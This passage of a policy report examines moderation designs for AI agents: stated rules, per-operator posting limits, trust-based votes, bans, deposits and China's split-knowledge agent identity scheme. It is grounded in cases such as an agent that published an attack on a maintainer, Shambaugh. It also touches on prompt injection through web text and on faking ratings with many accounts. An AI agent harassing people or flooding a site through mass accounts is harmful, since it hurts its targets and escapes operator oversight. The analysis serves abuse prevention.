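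Friedman and Resnick's model assumes that the record of past conduct is accurate and that it matters to the person behind it. MJ Rathbun's record was accurate. Readers could see the request, the attack and the apology, and Shambaugh could reconstruct the agent's activity hour by hour. But the operator lost only the account. Records in the ERC-8004 registries are not reliably accurate, because someone can spend a few cents to add praise to one agent's record or ruin another's.

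The two cases also call for different information about owners. If GitHub had known who ran MJ Rathbun, it could have contacted that person on the first day, even if readers saw only the pseudonym. That might not have prevented the first post, since the operator was not reading what the agent wrote. In the registry, it would help to know how many people control the reviewers. A reader who knew that one operator controlled 80 wallets could count their 800 perfect scores as a single opinion.

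## Which moderation designs carry over to AI agents

When a person breaks a forum's rules, the same person read the rules, wrote the post and loses the account. With an AI agent, the model reads the rules and writes the post, but the operator owns the account and bears any penalty, sometimes without having read either. A moderation design can therefore work on agents by changing what the model writes or by giving the operator a reason to step in.

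A site's power over agents also depends on where they operate. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems run by one organisation, shared environments where several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. They argue that at each step, control shifts further from the operator to shared standards and public infrastructure. Moltbook is closest to a shared environment, because its owner can set rules for everyone who posts there. The attack on Shambaugh took place in an open environment, where no single site could have stopped the operator from publishing it.

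### Stated rules

People follow a posted rule if they notice it and want to comply. Agents on Moltbook download the site's instructions before each visit, so they can hardly miss the rules. Whether they comply depends on the model's training and its other instructions. In laboratory tests, models told to refuse every challenge nearly always refused. Agents on Chirper were less willing to repeat a toxic post after they were prompted to consider the harm.

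In the laboratory tests, however, the researchers gave the instructions as the operator. A site's rules usually reach the agent as text on a web page, and companies train their models to give such text less weight than the operator's instructions because attackers hide commands in web pages. If the persona file contains "Don't stand down" and the site asks for courtesy, the agent will probably follow the persona file. Moltbook has an advantage because owners agree to its checklist when they install the skill. Even so, rewriting the checklist barely changed how often agents replied or voted in the four days researchers could observe, and none of Moltbook's rule changes concerned insults.

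Rules place almost no burden on honest users, which is reason enough for sites to have them. Prompts to reconsider a post are less promising for agents, because they work partly by giving an angry person time to calm down. A program doesn't get angry, so for an agent the prompt is just another instruction.

### Limits on new accounts

Limits on new accounts rely on most people not bothering to run many accounts. An operator's software can do this without effort.

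Moltbook limited each new account to 3 posts and 20 comments on its first day. Under that limit, an operator who opened 1,000 accounts a day could make 3,000 posts and 20,000 comments from new accounts alone. If the limit applied to each operator instead, the totals would be 3 posts and 20 comments, however many accounts the operator opened.

The gap widens as the accounts age, because Moltbook allowed older accounts 100 comments a day. After opening 1,000 accounts a day for 30 days, the operator would have 29,000 older accounts and 1,000 new ones. Together they could post 2.92 million comments a day, more than the whole site produced on its busiest day.

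A limit per operator works only if operators can't easily get a second identity. Moltbook already links each agent to an X account, but one person can open many X accounts, so a limit per X account would change little. Checking people's identities would make a large difference, even if an operator could borrow some from other people.

| What the limit counts | What the operator has | Posts on the first day | Comments on the first day |
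|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accounts | 1,000 agent accounts | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| X accounts | 1,000 agents, each with its own X account | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Verified people | 1,000 agents, one identity | 3 | 20 |
| Verified people | 1,000 agents, 50 identities, 49 of them borrowed | 150 | 1,000 |

These figures are calculations, and no site has tested a per-operator limit on agents. The evidence for Moltbook's per-account limit is also weak, because the number of comments was collapsing across the whole site in the week the limit took effect.

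Volume limits also do little for the victim of a targeted attack. Twenty comments aimed at one person in a day would be serious harassment, and the agent that attacked Shambaugh did most of the damage with one post. Limiting how many messages one operator's agents can send to a person who hasn't replied would be more useful, though this too is untested.

A limit per operator would also restrict honest operators who run several agents. If the limit were three posts on the first day, someone with five agents would have to divide those three posts among them. The problem would be bigger for companies that host agents for customers, because all of a host's customers would share one allowance if the site treated the host as the operator. To prevent this, the host would have to tell the site which customer owns each agent, and the site would have to trust the host.

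### Peer votes and reports

Voting works among people when voters are independent and authors care about their scores. Neither condition holds reliably for agents. Moltbook's agents hardly ever downvoted, and votes there and ratings in the ERC-8004 registries were easy to fake. A low score affects an agent only if the model reads it or the operator checks it.

Votes could still help other participants decide whom to trust if fake accounts couldn't add to the total. AgentValve, Zhang and colleagues' payment system for agent markets, attempts this by having each agent decide how much it will risk on each of the others. A payment goes through only if enough of this trust remains unused between the payer and the recipient, directly or through intermediaries.

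Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to an attacker's account, and no other honest agent trusts the attacker. Honest agents can have at most 20 units at risk at any one time. The attacker can create thousands of fake accounts that trust one another with 1,000 units each, but all trust from honest agents still has to pass through those two links. In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. When a buyer leaves negative feedback, the system permanently removes the trust behind that payment.

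This makes malicious feedback a new danger, because an attacker could pose as a buyer and use up the trust between honest agents. The design requires an attacker to pay honest sellers first and limits the number of links in a payment's route. With a limit of five links, an attacker can destroy at most four units of trust between honest agents for each unit it has paid them.

AgentValve protects money, but earlier systems applied the same principle to abuse. Zhang and colleagues cite SumUp, which limits the influence of fake voters, and Ostra, which limits unwanted messages. A forum for agents could likewise let recipients reject messages, and each rejection would reduce the trust that let the sender reach them. A harasser would then gain no reach by opening a thousand new accounts. Applying this to insults between agents is an inference, since neither system was built for that purpose.

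The burden falls on honest newcomers, who start with no trust. In AgentValve, a new seller has to pay a fee to one of a set of accounts chosen in advance to get its first link. This fee is another form of dues. The system also needs someone to choose those accounts.

Reports from people should carry over better than votes by agents. A person insulted by an agent has the same reason to complain as a person insulted by a human, and the site can judge the post without knowing who wrote it. However, a report usually leads to a decision about one account, and the agent's operator may have others.

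### Bans

A ban deters abuse only if the owner values the account and would find it hard to replace. An operator who moves the same agent to a new account may lose little more than the old account's followers and score.

A ban silences an agent's account as effectively as a person's. Moltbook almost completely silenced the four accounts that had flooded it with comments. Those accounts mostly posted spam, but a site can silence an abusive account the same way.

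Deleting an agent's hostile posts quickly may also protect other agents. In Wang and colleagues' simulated conversations, hostility hardly spread when the researchers redacted hostile messages before other agents stored them.

A wrongful ban on one agent probably does less harm than bans that cut people off from businesses and groups they had built over many years, because an honest operator can easily start again. But if the agent posts through its owner's personal account, the owner has as much to lose as any other user. The threat of a ban should then deter abuse better, but a wrongful ban would do more harm.

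### Entry fees and deposits

Fees and deposits carry over to agents better than waiting periods do, because the total cost rises with every account. A deposit of $5 per account would tie up $5 for a person with one agent, and $150,000 in a month for an operator who opens 1,000 accounts a day.

A harasser who needs only one account would have to deposit only $5, and a much larger deposit would shut out poorer users. Fees and deposits are therefore more useful against mass posting than against a personal attack. They also deter only operators who consider the cost. An operator who never reads the agent's posts may not realize the deposit is at risk until it is gone.

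The evidence for deposits comes from economic models, not observed abuse, although faked ratings in the agent registries suggest that fees of a few cents are too low to prevent them.

### Binding an agent to its operator

Identity binding lets a site penalize the person who can rewrite an agent's persona file or switch the agent off. Studies of people suggest that this could help, but not that operators' names must be public. Comments on the Huffington Post improved when accounts became harder to replace, even though commenters could still use made-up names. The only direct evidence about an agent's operator is the Shambaugh case, in which the agent went quiet after its target asked the operator to stop it. Operators have more reason to read what their agents write if a site can find them, but nobody has tested whether they do.

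*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies selling software for managing agents already treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. The companies' products register each agent and tie it to a verified person or organisation. The methods for doing this differ in who learns the owner's name and whether a platform can act against the owner.

| Form of binding | Who knows the owner | Can the platform limit or ban the owner? |
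|---|---|---|
| Public owner name | Everyone | Yes, if someone checks the name |
| Owner known only to the platform | The platform, and anyone who obtains its records | Yes |
| One credential per person for each platform | The issuer knows who has a credential, but not which agents belong to them | Yes, without learning the name |
| Split knowledge, as in China's scheme | Two agencies each hold half of the link | No, only the individual agent |

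Public names let victims and journalists find an agent's operator, but they also let people harass the operator in return. If only the platform knows the name, other users can't look it up, but hackers might steal it, as they did in South Korea. A third design gives each person one credential per platform, which is Friedman and Resnick's permanent pseudonym issued to operators instead of agents. The platform could apply the limit of 3 posts and 20 comments to each credential, or ban every agent that shares one, without learning the operator's name. But if the issuer keeps no link between people and credentials, a court couldn't find the operator of an agent that had defamed somebody.

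None of these forms lets other users see when an operator has replaced the model or rewritten the persona file. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountability record on a blockchain. This could show when the code behind an account had changed, although a persona file is ordinary text and might not count as code. They have built a prototype to measure how much computing these checks require and simulated the reputation system, but have not tested the design on a working network.

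### China's split-knowledge scheme

He et al. describe a national identity system for AI agents in China. The system is meant to prove that someone is accountable for an agent without revealing who that is to platforms, customers or other agents. Some of the paper's authors work for the bodies that run the system. They wrote before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so they report no results.

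1. The owner proves their identity once to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, with checks that include their face. The ministry then gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number but not the name. The number stays the same for that person at the Center, but other organisations that use the service get different numbers for the same person.
2. The owner installs the Center's software and registers each agent's cryptographic key. The Center issues a credential showing that a verified owner stands behind the agent.
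3. When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, it presents proof from this credential. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of it, but never sees the owner's name or the reference number.
4. To find the owner, a legal authority must first require the Center to hand over the reference number for the agent, and then require the ministry to match that number to a person.

The ministry can identify only the person and the Center only the agent, so neither can unmask an owner alone, and a hacker who broke into one would get only half of the link. But this protection is organisational, not mathematical. Both bodies belong to the same state, which can compel both, and no technical barrier would stop an improper request. Each body can log its own step, but no one can combine the logs into a complete record of who has been unmasked, and the system can't notify the owner.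 He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better, although the state would probably appoint those parties too.

The scheme has a serious gap for moderation because it hides owners so completely that the platform can't tell when two agents belong to the same person. The owner of a banned agent can register another. He and colleagues acknowledge that platforms therefore can't ban owners and that owners can't build up a reputation across their agents. In the worked example, an operator could still register 1,000 agents with 1,000 valid credentials and make 3,000 posts and 20,000 comments on the first day.

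The Center can cut off all of an owner's agents at once, and services that check credentials would reject them from their next call onward. But it may do so only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, so a platform can't use this power against someone who merely breaks its rules. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may ask, whether the block would apply to existing agents or only to new ones, or how an owner could appeal.

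The ministry's service already gives each organisation its own stable number for the same person, which could close the gap. If a platform received such a number for each agent's owner, it could limit and ban owners without learning who they are, and two platforms couldn't use their numbers to match owners. This is an inference from how the service works. The numbers would also let the platform see which agents share an owner, which the present design prevents.

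### The case for operators' privacy, and the objections

He and colleagues argue that individuals and small businesses have good reason not to reveal their legal identity to every platform their agents use. Platforms have often used what they know about people to exploit them commercially. Agents may increase this risk, because an agent that books appointments, makes purchases and posts in forums leaves a more detailed record of its owner's life than occasional posts would. Operators also face the danger that the Blizzard employee faced when he gave his real name.

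Hiding an owner's name doesn't always keep the owner anonymous, because an agent's activity may reveal whose it is, as when it books appointments for one household. Agents in the Chinese scheme also have permanent public addresses, so services can compare records to reconstruct an agent's activity across them, though without the owner's name.

The strongest objection to any scheme that can trace an agent to its owner is the risk of surveillance. He et al. warn that an authority given this power for serious crime may later use it for minor offences or routine monitoring. The State Information Center can also link all of one person's agents into a single profile, and one request to the ministry would then reveal that person's name. He et al. conclude that such a system is defensible only where courts effectively restrain the authorities, but they don't judge whether China meets that condition.

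Identity checks exclude people who lack the right documents or are unwilling to submit to a face scan. Registering an agent in the Chinese scheme is voluntary under present law, but managing without a credential becomes harder as more services ask for one. Charging less for verified accounts or giving them higher limits would have a similar effect.

Real-name systems tend to create a black market in verified accounts. Someone can pay, pressure or trick another person into passing the check, and any trace would then lead to that person. The Chinese scheme is especially vulnerable because one check lets a person register any number of agents. A limit per owner would make borrowed identities much less useful. The operator in the worked example would need 1,000 people instead of one to make the 3,000 posts. The limit would still not stop someone who needs only one borrowed identity for a single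 attack.

Platforms abroad may not recognise an identity issued elsewhere, or may not ask for one. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong legal safeguards will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that agent networks will also split between these two groups of countries. An operator who wants to avoid checks can already post on a foreign site, as the Korean judges found that people did under the real-name law.

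The Chinese scheme also has a drawback for victims. Under it, Shambaugh could not have found the operator himself and would have had to persuade the authorities to trace them. He and colleagues accept this drawback because a system that let victims unmask owners would also let harassers do it. In practice, the police might not investigate an insulting blog post.

### Rules in the United States, the European Union and China

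The American rules relevant to agents deal more with disclosure and harmful content than with ownership. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator can comply by disclosing that the account is a bot, without saying who runs it. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* that federal law also penalises people who publish non-consensual deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images or videos of real people. A prosecutor still has to find the person responsible, and neither law requires a site to know who that is.

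The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output. The marks show that a machine produced the content but don't identify whose machine it was. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and identity documents before letting them sell. This binds each seller to an owner known to the platform, but the rule doesn't cover an agent that only posts comments.

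The EU is introducing digital identity wallets, which let people choose which details to share with a service. One group of researchers sees three problems with relying on these wallets for AI agents. An owner can choose to share nothing, an agent may make thousands of transactions that each require a decision about what to share, and a court has no built-in way to find an owner who refuses to cooperate. A site could address the first problem by admitting only agents whose owners share proof of identity.

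China goes furthest, and Gao and colleagues describe it as the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on all AI-generated content that people publish online. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that China's market regulator published standards in June 2026 that include a unified identity system for agents. The state broadcaster 央视新闻 adds in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) that officials issued the first batch of more than 2,000 traceable codes to agents in key industries. The standards are guidance and don't make registration compulsory.

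A new draft of China's rules for online services would put more pressure on operators. The country's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2026), published it on 3 July 2026 and invited comments until 2 August. *《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (卢, 2026) contains the full text. Services would have to refuse users who don't provide a real identity, and the rules would ban using another person's identity or unlawfully obtaining someone else's account. Services could re-check suspicious accounts and, if the identity turned out to be false, close them and bar their owners from registering again.

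The draft also forbids using many accounts to post illegal or harmful material in bulk. According to *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), from the state broadcaster 央视新闻, platforms would have to develop early-warning models for online abuse and to respond with identity checks, warnings or limits on an account's reach. Serious offenders could be put on a list that bars them from providing online services. The draft's identity rules don't single out agents, but a program has no legal identity, so an agent's account would presumably have to be in the name of a person or organisation.

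The same draft prohibits content that incites unlawful assemblies or demonstrations, so records that help the police trace a harasser would also help them trace someone who organised a protest. This is a concrete example of the surveillance objection, whether or not the rules reduce abuse.

Chinese courts have also begun to divide responsibility between operators and the companies behind the models. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under a Supreme People's Court opinion, a provider is liable for harm caused by generative AI software only if it is at fault. According to the court's commentary, as a system becomes more autonomous, its developers and providers owe a greater duty of care relative to users. Moltbook's terms instead place sole responsibility on the user, however independently the agent acts.

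### What large platforms require of agents

Large platforms' published rules on AI mostly concern content. Gao and colleagues examined 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Most of those platforms applied existing bans to such content or required users to label it. The study predates Moltbook. A label on a post also doesn't reveal who runs the agent or how many other agents they run.

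Some sites have long had rules for automated accounts. GitHub's terms allow each person one free "machine account" besides their own and hold whoever set it up responsible for it. GitHub can't easily enforce this limit because it asks for little more than an email address, and the rule didn't help Shambaugh identify the operator who had targeted him. Discord keeps bots separate from ordinary users, labels them and ties each one to a developer's account. Wikipedia's volunteers approve bots before they edit at scale, and each bot's page names the account of its operator, who may use a pseudonym. Wikipedia's arrangement shows that a site can hold operators to account without knowing their legal names, at least when volunteers are willing to review each bot. Reviewing the tens of thousands of agents that joined Moltbook in a week would be much harder.

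Rules for agents may also discourage useful ones. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a dispute over whether a platform may stop people from letting agents operate their existing accounts. In the model, if the platform can refuse any agent, users and developers invest less in building good ones. If users have an unconditional right to use agents, developers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu prefer to protect agents that meet set standards, such as proving the user's permission, keeping auditable records and respecting posting limits. They find a stronger case for platform control where an agent could harm third parties, as on a social network. Their simulations are illustrative.

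### The designs ranked by strength of evidence

The list below ranks each design by how well the evidence shows that it reduces abuse by agents, not by how promising it looks. Penalties that reach the operator rank fifth because no one has tested them on agents, though they may well matter most, since they address the ease of replacing an account. Peer votes rank last because the fairly extensive evidence about them is mostly unfavourable.

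| Rank | Design | Evidence on agents | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bans and removal of posts | Moltbook silenced four very active accounts, and removing hostile messages early kept simulated agents from becoming more hostile | That the benefit lasts when the operator can return under a new account |
| 2 | Stated rules | Experiments show that models follow instructions closely, but Moltbook's rule changes had unclear effects | That a site's rules work when the persona file conflicts with them |
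| 3 | Limits on new accounts | One comparison before and after Moltbook's limit, during a general fall in activity | That counting per operator would work better, and that it would reduce insults as well as volume |
| 4 | Entry fees and deposits | Economic models and calculations, and the failure of very low fees to prevent mass ratings in agent registries | That harassers respond to costs as dishonest sellers do in the models |
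| 5 | Identity binding with penalties for the operator | One operator whose agent went quiet after its target asked, plus studies of people | That operators whom a site can find will supervise their agents |
| 6 | Peer votes and reports | Agents rarely voted against harmful posts, and faked votes and ratings were cheap | That limited trust between accounts would make votes reliable, and that reports from human targets work as they do against human abusers |
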